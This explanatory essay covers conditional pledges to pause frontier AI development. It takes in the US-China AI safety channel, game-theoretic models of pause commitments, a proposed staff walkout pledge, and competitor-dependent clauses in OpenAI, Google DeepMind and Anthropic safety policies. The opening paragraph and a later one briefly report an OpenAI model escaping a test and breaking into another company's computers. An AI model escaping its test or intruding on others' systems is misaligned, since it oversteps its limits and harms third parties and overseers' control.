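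Suppose a Chinese model escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July. Beijing could use the channel to warn Washington, which might keep the Americans from mistaking an accident for an attack. But neither country would have to stop anything, whereas *Coordinated Pausing* would require other developers to pause related work once notified. The channel is also a poor way to check on a rival, because each side decides what to report about itself.

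The new channel may still make a later agreement easier to reach. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", as quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If their leaders decided to negotiate a pause, officials who already exchange information about dangerous models could build on those contacts.

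Bessent described the next stage in a speech on 10 November, before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said the need to engage in new areas of risk management would grow as the technology advanced. That leaves some room for a wider agenda, but the dialogue he outlined included no commitment to slow AI development.

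### Beijing's answer in December

On 8 December, a Bloomberg reporter cited Amodei's post and asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China agreed with cooperating in that way to slow AI down. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that the ministry had noted the remarks. According to *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service Yicai, she said China supported in-depth exchanges on AI safety at the United Nations and other multilateral forums, practical cooperation, and a global governance framework with broad consensus.

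In the English version carried by The News International, she also said that governments must "promptly improve measures to prevent it from getting out of control". She didn't mention a pause in her answer.

The ministry's tone was much friendlier in December than in September, when it was responding to an essay that asked Washington to restrict China. This time it was responding to a proposal which China would join on the same terms as everyone else, so the softer answer is weak evidence that Beijing's policy on slowing down had changed. It does suggest that Chinese officials will discuss the subject more readily when the proposal doesn't include chip controls.

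China's own initiatives had promoted wider participation in AI more than restraint. In July, Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and urged countries to embrace the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. Hajdari reports that Chinese developers must pass government safety and content reviews before releasing a model, but that the rules do not cover changes they make afterwards.

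Mao's preference for the United Nations also conflicts with American policy. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control", as Stan reports. China wants to discuss AI safety in the kind of forum that the United States refuses to let govern AI. Their bilateral dialogue avoids that dispute, but neither government has publicly said it will discuss a pause there.

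## When a promise to pause if the other side does can change the outcome

Suppose Washington or Beijing offered to pause AI development if the other did. The government receiving the offer would want to know whether the pledger would stop once its rival had, or carry on and take the lead. That depends on how the pledger values four possible outcomes.

### Four payoffs

The table gives each outcome an example value for the pledger. Higher numbers are better.

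| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pledger pauses | a = 10 | d = 0 |
| Pledger races | b = 7 | c = 3 |

The rival has its own four values, which may differ. A deal is worth discussing only if both sides prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, so a must be greater than c. Pausing alone is usually the worst outcome, so c is greater than d. Whether the promise is useful then depends on a and b.

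If b were 12 instead of 7, this would be a prisoner's dilemma. The pledger would do better by racing whatever the rival did, getting 12 instead of 10 if the rival paused and 3 instead of 0 if it raced. It would therefore gain 2 by breaking its promise once the rival had paused. The rival can work this out in advance, so it has no reason to believe the promise unless something else, such as a penalty greater than 2, would make the pledger keep it.

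With b at 7, the two sides are in an assurance game. Once the rival has stopped, the pledger would lose 3 by carrying on, so it has a selfish reason to keep its word. But a mutual race is also stable, because a side that stops alone drops from 3 to 0. Both sides can therefore prefer a mutual pause and still race for years because each expects the other to keep racing. A promise can help by changing those expectations.

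A pledger with b at 12 has reason to make the same promise, because in both games each side wants the other to stop, whatever it plans to do itself. A rival that hears only the promise learns little about which game the pledger is playing, so pledgers look for ways to ensure that they would lose something by breaking their promise.

### How sure a side has to be

Let p be the probability, in the pledger's judgement, that the rival will pause. The expected value of pausing is pa + (1 − p)d, and the expected value of racing is pb + (1 − p)c. Pausing is at least as good when

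p(a − b) ≥ (1 − p)(c − d),

which rearranges, in an assurance game, to

p ≥ (c − d) / ((c − d) + (a − b)).

The pledger loses c − d by pausing while the rival races, and gains a − b by pausing instead of racing when the rival has stopped. In the example both are 3, so the pledger needs to think the rival is at least 50% likely to pause.

Now suppose the pledger could limit the damage from a rival that cheats, so that d is 2 instead of 0. The loss from pausing alone falls to 1, and the required confidence falls to 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. A pause can therefore become worthwhile even if the rival is no more trustworthy. Discovering violations quickly or starting with a small, short pause would limit the damage in this way.

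The same formula explains why a pledger that dreads being overtaken may refuse a deal it would like both sides to keep. If pausing alone were worth −24, the pledger would need to be 90% sure that its rival would pause too.

### Whether the AI race is an assurance game

People who argue for racing often treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject that argument in *Against racing to AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) They argue that its supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the premises of the case for racing are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race towards it raises the risk of war between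 great powers and of losing control of the technology. They conclude that the contest is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game.

A blog post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, quantifies this. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0, so a is 0. A side that builds it alone gains W if the system does what that side wants, but everyone loses D if the system escapes control, which happens with probability q, so b is (1 − q)W − qD. Once q exceeds W/(W + D), b falls below a and the race becomes an assurance game. That threshold is 50% if disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

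Passing that point makes a mutual pause stable, but it doesn't make either side confident enough to begin one. The post assumes that when both sides build, each has an even chance of winning, and that losing is as bad as winning is good. Putting its payoffs into the formula for p gives

p ≥ (1 − q)W / qD.

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side that puts the risk at 10% has to be certain that its rival will pause. At 20% it needs to be 44% sure, and at 50% only 11%. The post correctly notes that the fear of losing cannot turn the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, since it affects neither a nor b. But it does increase the loss from pausing alone. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, a side that puts the risk at 20% needs to be 62% sure instead of 44%.

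Readers of the post objected that some leaders may value winning as highly as they fear disaster, for instance because they hope superintelligence will let them live almost forever. Leaders also act on the risk they believe in, which may differ from the true risk. Trump dismisses the danger, so his q is close to zero. At a risk that low, a leader who sees more to gain from winning than to lose from losing may even prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause, in which case no promise from Beijing would interest him.

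The side that is behind needs more persuading. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries, one of which may have a lead. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses gives up speed for complete safety. They find that a country will match its rival's pause if it believes

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1.

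Here C is the harm from losing control, measured in multiples of the value of winning safely. W is now the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is the country's chance of winning when it and its rival make the same choice. B measures how much racing helps against a rival that pauses, and is smaller when the technology is more uncertain.

Take a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with little uncertainty (B = 1.5). If the countries are level, they fall into one of three situations:

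- If C is below about 1.6, both race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game.
- If C is above about 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced.

If one country has an 88% chance of winning, it would match a pause however small C was, but the follower would do so only if C were at least 3.6. If both put C at 3, the leader would keep its promise to pause, but the follower would break its own promise and race to overtake the leader.

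Two of the paper's writers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the model's assumptions favor pausing. In the model, a country that pauses can still win the race, so the pause resembles careful development more than a halt. A country that expected to win would find a real halt harder to accept.

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that greater danger will not slow a race that is already under way. A runaway AI would ruin both its builder and the rival. If the rival is going to build one anyway, a country faces that disaster whether it stops or not, so its decision depends only on the prize for being first.

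A shared disaster lowers c and d by the same amount, so the loss from pausing alone stays the same. This is also true in the blog post's model. But a mutual pause avoids the disaster, so greater danger still lowers b relative to a. Tan assumes that the rival will continue, and Tan's conclusion holds for a country that is sure of this. A conditional pledge is an attempt to change that belief. According to Tan, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon from the US research organisation RAND, studies the choice before the race begins. It finds that cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

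Tan also predicts that "warning shots", meaning disasters too small to end civilisation, will fail to slow the race. The Hugging Face break-in is mixed evidence for this. OpenAI briefly suspended some training afterwards, and rival chief executives endorsed pacing without agreeing on a rate.

*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models the choice for companies. A firm weighs the extra profit from further development against the chance that the development would end all profits for good. If another month of work would raise future profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of disaster, the firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

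The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be a fanatic that will never stop. If the firms trust each other very little, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both stable. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Stopping is permanent in this model, so a firm risks more by trusting its rival than it would if the pause were temporary.

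*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and either can last in between. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less by waiting for it.

A conditional pledge is therefore most useful when the risk is moderate. Leaders who see little danger will break the pledge or never make it, and those who see extreme danger don't need one to pause. Nobody knows which range of risk the real race is in, and Washington, Beijing and the laboratories may each be in a different one.

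### Two promises that keep the race going

Even if two companies in an assurance game sincerely promise to pause if the other does, both may keep racing. Suppose OpenAI copied Anthropic's June offer, so that each company had promised to pause if the other did. Both would keep their promises if both paused, but also if neither did, because a company breaks such a promise only by continuing after the other has stopped. Since the companies are already racing, the promises alone wouldn't require either to stop first.

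Hassabis had tentatively supported a mutual pause, and *Racing to Ruin* quotes Amodei as saying of it at Davos, "I would prefer that." Both companies carried on without either man breaking his word.

Setting a common date can break this deadlock. The companies could agree in February that both will stop on 1 March. Neither then has to wait for the other to stop first, although each still needs enough confidence that the other will stop.

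A neutral third party could also declare the condition met. Each side would tell it privately that it was willing to stop, and the third party would announce the pause only after hearing from both. This would protect a government that fears looking weak if it offers first and its rival refuses.

The remaining solution is a threshold pledge, which binds its signers only once a stated number of companies have signed. Companies can meet that condition without pausing first. If there are two companies and the threshold is two, both are bound when the second one signs.

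### Assurance contracts

Economists call this kind of arrangement an assurance contract. Many crowdfunding campaigns work this way, collecting money only if enough people pledge to reach the target. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains the idea with a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. If everyone helps, each resident gets a payoff of 900. A resident who stays home while the others build it gets 950. If nobody helps, everyone gets 0. A resident who works alone wastes the effort and gets −100.

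This is a prisoner's dilemma with two separate problems. Residents don't want to work for nothing, and they would like others to do the work for them. If the mayor announces that building will start only when enough people have agreed to help, nobody risks the −100 any more, but residents can still hope to get 950 by staying at home. If the mayor requires everyone to agree, that hope disappears too, because a single refusal means there will be no dike, and the dilemma becomes an assurance game.

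An AI pause that required every frontier developer to sign would likewise prevent any of them from continuing while the others stopped, as long as they all kept their word. But any one developer could block the pause by refusing to sign. Requiring fewer signers would make the pause easier to start, but the hold-outs could continue and take the lead, which is a bigger gain than the few days' work someone saves by shirking on the dike.

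Mutual refusal is still stable under an ordinary assurance contract. If residents all expect at least one neighbour to refuse, they expect to gain nothing by signing, so even a short walk to the town hall is enough to deter them, and the refusals they expected then happen.

Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays the signers if too few people sign. Suppose the dike is worth 100 to each resident and goes ahead only if everyone signs. Each signer pays 90 if it goes ahead and receives 5 from the organiser if it doesn't. A resident who signs gains 10 if all the others sign and 5 if anyone else refuses, while a resident who refuses gets 0 either way. Signing is best whatever the neighbours do, so everyone signs and the organiser never pays the 5.

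This works perfectly only if the organiser knows how much the project is worth to people. In one of Tabarrok's examples, where the organiser doesn't know, the contract succeeds about half the time. Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the idea has done well in laboratory experiments. In one of them, described in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas found that offering the bonus only to early contributors made fundraising more likely to succeed.

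For AI, somebody would have to promise a bonus big enough to interest a government or a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The contract also depends on signers keeping their promises once it succeeds. A bonus can persuade a developer to sign, but it can't stop the developer from training a model in secret afterwards.

### A walkout by laboratory staff

In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a threshold pledge for employees. Signers would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months once at least N employees at each frontier laboratory had signed. They could take leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety research. The proposal leaves N and K open but names seven laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

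Organisers would first survey researchers to find out what version of the pledge, if any, they would accept. They would then build a secure website where employees signed with their real names and proved where they worked. The site would publish the number of signers at each laboratory, without naming the laboratory, and would reveal people's names only if the pledge took effect. Signers could see when the count was nearing the threshold and prepare for it.

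The conditional pledge removes the risk of walking out alone, but signers could still lose their jobs when everyone walked out together. Many of the researchers in the United States come from other countries, and those on some work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Staff at the Chinese laboratories could face government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing their jobs. The proposer knew of no risk-free way to verify signers' work email addresses without their employers finding out, and was not in a position to lead the project.

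The pledge needs N signers at every laboratory, so the least willing workforce can block it. If organisers dropped the Chinese laboratories to make success more likely, signers in the West would slow their own employers while Alibaba and DeepSeek continued. One reader estimated that the laboratories they trusted least were only two to five months behind the leader, so a long walkout would need those laboratories' staff too.

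A small N would be easier to reach, but a laboratory with thousands of employees could manage without a few dozen of them. Doing without them is getting easier as AI takes over more of the work, and the proposer agreed that researchers might be running out of time to have a major effect.

Even if the pledge never took effect, the number of staff who signed it would be better evidence of how worried they were than the number who signed "Pacing the Frontier". Those signers risked little, whereas signing this pledge would mean accepting a real chance of losing a job.

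### What people do in experiments

Many people cooperate if others do, even when they could make more money by cheating. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A student earned 1 for each token kept, while each token put into a common project earned all four members 0.4. Contributing therefore helped the group but cost the contributor money, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The students stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others.

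Half of the participants gave more when others gave more. About 30% gave nothing whatever the others did, and 14% matched the others up to about half of the tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. Some of this may be confusion, since people show a similar pattern when they play against computers, which gain nothing from their generosity. But for anyone who really prefers to match others, a is greater than b even when it would not be based on money alone, so a promise to match can be sincere.

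Only four students matched the others' contributions exactly. Most of the conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others did, so contributions would keep falling if the game were repeated. Two countries that each promised to slow down "as much as the other" could gradually return to full speed in the same way, so a fixed limit would be safer.

Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, tested something close to a threshold pledge. In the experiment, 195 participants played in groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round they either kept 10 points or put them into a project that paid 6 points to every member. In some groups, members simply chose whether to contribute. In others, they could say "I contribute only if at least k others do", and a computer then picked the largest group of contributors that satisfied everyone's conditions.

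That rule resolves the deadlock. If all five say they will contribute only if the other four do, their conditions allow either everyone or nobody to contribute, and the computer chooses everyone. Over the last ten rounds, 93% of members contributed under this rule, compared with 60% in the groups without it. In another version, each participant had a 20% chance of getting no benefit from the project, and nobody knew which of the others would get none. Among those who did benefit, the rates were 81% with the rule and 53% without it.

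The computer also carried out every promise, so nobody could cheat. The rule's advantage appeared mainly in the second half, after people had had time to learn. Governments negotiating an AI pause would have no such guarantee that promises would be kept, and they might not get ten rounds to practice.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 172 pairs of people race each other without any such rule. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised that player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

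Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose Unsafe. An opponent's Unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, and the setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt both sides. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether fear of a shared disaster leads to restraint, but it does suggest that people respond more to their rival's moves than to the level of risk.

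## Company safety rules that depend on what competitors do

AI companies tied parts of their safety rules to their rivals' behaviour well before the offers of 2026. OpenAI did so in 2018, Anthropic in 2023 and Google DeepMind by early 2025. Most of these rules were the reverse of a conditional pause pledge, because the companies promised to be careful but kept the right to relax if a rival was careless.

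### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its charter, published when it was still a young non-profit laboratory, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It planned to settle the details case by case, but said it would typically step aside if the project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

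The rival would keep going with OpenAI's help, so nobody would need to check that it had stopped, as they would in a mutual pause. But OpenAI would have to decide that the other project shared its values, took safety seriously and was likely to succeed soon, and it could dispute any of these if it didn't want to step aside. The promise also does nothing when neither company is ahead.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited this clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as a way of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. Desmarais (2026) compared them with the charter in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* and found that they didn't mention stepping aside. In *Our Principles*, OpenAI said it now expected to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before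 proceeding further with our work". That could mean a pause, but OpenAI didn't say what would trigger one or name a rival. The old charter was still on its website in June, so it is unclear whether the 2018 promise stands.

### Permission to loosen

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its set of rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and guarding against them. When it revised the framework in April 2025, it added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* attaches four conditions. The company would:

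1. rigorously confirm that the risks had really changed;
2. publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
3. assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and cited a statement by Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI has since published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to comply with European law. In that document, OpenAI said it would continue to "use and evolve" the Preparedness Framework alongside the new rules.

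Google DeepMind also said that its safety measures might depend on what competitors did, and later partly withdrew from that position. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described securing AI systems as a "collective-action problem", meaning that everyone gains if all companies make the effort, but one company achieves much less alone. In that month's version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it added that its own adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

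Google DeepMind dropped that wording from the next version, *Frontier Safety Framework 3*, in September 2025. The wording is also absent from the same passage of *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1*, published on 17 April 2026, according to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Both versions keep the claim that certain measures protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Google DeepMind therefore still gives the reason for an exception, but in that passage it no longer reserves the right to make one.

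### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further than the others by promising to stop training. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each required. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" if a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security. ASL-3 protections include guarding a model against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers.

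Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The exception had broadened over time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), trace it to the 2023 policy, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

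Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, a little over three months before its June offer to pause if others did. It kept the protections it already had but moved the most demanding measures, such as security strong enough to resist well-resourced states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It also dropped its general promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short.

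The company replaced it with three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two apply only to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
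- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.
- If a competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first commitment resembles Amodei's September plan to slow down only within the American lead. The second is closer to a conditional pause pledge, but a single competitor that is careless, or that Anthropic cannot assess, keeps it from applying.

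Anthropic has amended the text several times since. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, which it described as a minor change (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where none of the three commitments applied. The same version narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow overall progress enough to keep it constant.

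### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's comment to TIME, which questioned whether it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

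Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave further reasons in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next capability thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed hackers by then except pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work so severely that the effect would be similar. He said staff therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model fell short of the threshold, because concluding otherwise could badly damage the company. He did not think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

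Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would alarm anyone. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping to produce weapons. Nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company might remain in this "grey zone" for a long time, unable to show either that its models were safe or that they were dangerous. Karnofsky expected that if it stopped alone during that time, outsiders would think it deluded, while its competitors raised money and recruited staff.

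### Two conditions with different defaults

"We will stop if you stop" and "we will stay careful unless you are careless" are much the same rule only when each company can see what the other is doing.

| What the company knows about its rival | "We will stop if you stop" | "We will stay careful unless you are careless" |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is holding back | Stops | Stays careful |
| The rival is not holding back | Carries on | May loosen its rules |
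| The company cannot tell | Carries on | Stays careful |

The bottom row matters most because AI companies keep much of their work secret. Without evidence of what its rival is doing, a company that has promised to stay careful must remain careful, while a company that has promised to stop if its rival stops can carry on.

As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and would lower them only if competitors were lax. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Both policies depend on what competitors do, but the old one let Anthropic lower its safeguards only when another developer was crossing a dangerous threshold without proper safeguards, while the new one lets Anthropic cross the threshold first.

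Under a stricter rule, Anthropic would pause unless it had evidence that its competitors were doing something dangerous enough to justify continuing. Karnofsky thought this rule was too risky to promise. A company can rarely tell what its competitors' safeguards are, or what their unreleased models can do, so it might have to pause at great cost even though nobody thought it useful. He described the three commitments more as a signal of Anthropic's intentions than as an attempt to solve the coordination problem.

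### How standards can fall in a chain

The careful default can still let safeguards weaken across the industry. Suppose four companies have safeguards that score 8, 7, 6 and 3 out of 10, and each reserves the right to drop to the level of its least careful rival. The company at 6 cites the one at 3 and drops to 3. The company at 8 might have been embarrassed to compare itself with an obscure laboratory known for weak safeguards, but it can now cite a respected competitor that has dropped to the same level. Soon all four are at 3, although three of them would have preferred to stay higher. If a newcomer releases a similar model with safeguards of 1, they can all drop again. If the newcomer later improves, the rule doesn't require the others to tighten their safeguards.

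Standards can fall even if nobody is careless to begin with. Suppose two companies' safeguards both score 8, and each company matches the other's safeguards but can see only some of them, so it underestimates the other's score by one point. Both see a 7 and drop to 7, then see a 6 and drop to 6, and after eight rounds neither has any safeguards left. OpenAI's fourth condition would prevent this if it meant staying one point above the rival's apparent level, since a company that saw a 7 would stay at 8. If each company underestimated the other by two points, standards would still fall.

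A company can easily misjudge whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable" to its own when the rival's published rules are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the published rules of twelve companies and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to determine whether the company had kept them. The median score was about 18%.

The argument that one company adds little to the risk is also a problem when several companies use it. Suppose a careless company's model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and four other companies each loosen their safeguards in a way that independently adds a 1% chance. Each can truthfully say that its own contribution is small compared with the existing risk, but together they raise the total to almost 9%. The last company to loosen its safeguards can make the argument most easily, because the others have already raised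 the risk. OpenAI's third condition would not necessarily prevent this, since each company could conclude that its own adjustment made no meaningful difference.

How much one company can achieve by being careful alone depends on the danger. If terrorists can already get help with a biological weapon from an unguarded model, they have less need to break another model's safeguards. But a model that might escape human control is dangerous even if a competitor's might too, so a competitor's carelessness is a poor reason to take fewer precautions against losing control.

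Anthropic's 2026 policy includes some protection against this kind of reasoning. If the argument that its own models add little risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's public mission. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. The third commitment can even lead to a series of improvements, because Anthropic has to match each one that a rival can easily copy.

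### Whether a careful company should drop out

Critics of the change mostly accepted that the old policy was unworkable, but objected that Anthropic had let people rely on it. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, said its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change before it had to break the promise. But he expected the change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and feared that "you should see one of the other guys" would become an excuse for almost any risk.

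Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, also worried that other companies would loosen their own rules and cite Anthropic's example without copying its new risk reports. They thought a real pause could have credibly signalled danger and might have prompted governments to act. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep.

A company has a strong case for staying in the race when the alternative is a halt of several years, which could leave it without advanced models to study and with little influence over those who build them. The case is weaker when the alternative is a short delay, since OpenAI and Anthropic each held up some training for a matter of weeks later in 2026 and remained leading developers. Outsiders also cannot easily test a company's belief that it is more responsible than whoever would replace it. Every developer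 can hold this belief, and none will drop out if they all act on it.

### Whether anyone has used these clauses

No company appears to have formally invoked such a rule. In December 2026, OpenAI was still competing with the other leading laboratories and had not stepped aside for any of them. OpenAI would have to acknowledge publicly that it was using its Preparedness Framework clause, and it does not appear to have done so. Google DeepMind removed its clause after about seven months, apparently without citing it to justify dropping a safeguard.

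In February 2026, Karnofsky discussed the possibility that Anthropic would eventually have had to use the exception in its old policy. He had considered keeping that policy until then, but thought this would teach other developers that they could scrap commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Anthropic rewrote the rule before it had to choose between pausing and using the exception.

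## Making a pledge costly to break

When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, the main consequence for the company was criticism. A government would want better protection than the threat of criticism before it stopped its own developers in return for a rival's promise, since a rival that planned to keep training in secret would make the same promise.

Talk can have some effect even when the speaker gives up nothing by it. In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) found that threats of this kind deterred opponents in the early rounds of a laboratory game, and that players who had made a threat became more eager to fight. But governments in an AI race would have far more at stake than those players, so they would look for evidence that a cheat could not easily fake.

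### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists call such evidence a costly signal, meaning one that an honest government is willing to send but a dishonest one would lose too much by sending. Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, each of which makes a promise more believable. In hand-tying, the pledger arranges to suffer a penalty if it breaks the promise. In a sunk-cost signal, the pledger takes a loss now, whatever happens later.

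*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two more mechanisms by considering separately when the pledger incurs a cost and whether keeping the pledge changes that cost. The table gives an AI example of each.

| | The bill is the same either way | The bill depends on whether the pledger keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Pays now | Sunk cost: a company deletes a half-trained model | Reducible cost: a company hands over a deposit and gets it back if it keeps the pause |
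| Pays later | Instalment cost: a company commits to fund ten years of outside inspections | Hand-tying: a president promises voters a pause and loses support by breaking the promise |

In 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI. Its paper *Decoding Intentions* gives Anthropic's early caution as an example of an instalment cost. Anthropic had held back its Claude chatbot until another company released a similarly capable one, and could not recover what the delay cost.

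Sunk costs are a poor way to make a pause pledge credible. With the same payoffs as before, a mutual pause is worth 10 and a mutual race is worth 3. Racing against a rival that has paused is worth 7 to an honest pledger and 12 to a cheat. If the rival will pause only when it believes the promise, being believed raises the honest pledger's payoff from 3 to 10, a gain of 7, and the cheat's from 3 to 12, a gain of 9. The cheat would therefore accept any up-front cost that the honest pledger would, so accepting one doesn't show that a pledger is honest.

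Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reach the same conclusion about the harder problem of how the United States could convince other countries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that an aggressive state gains more than a peaceful one from reassuring its rivals, so it would accept the same sunk costs and wait for its opportunity. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

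Hand-tying does better. If breaking the promise carries a penalty of 3, cheating is worth 9 instead of 12, which is less than the 10 from keeping the pause. A refundable deposit of 3 has the same effect, with the advantage that somebody already holds the money. An honest pledger loses nothing in either case. The penalty has to be larger if the cheat might escape it. If the chance of being penalized is only one in four, the penalty would have to exceed 8.

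Patell and Guest identify two further difficulties. If powerful AI made a country much richer and stronger, a penalty that looks enormous today might seem trivial by the time the country was tempted to break its pledge. Leaders are also replaced in elections or changed by power, so one president's honest promise is weak evidence of what the next will do.

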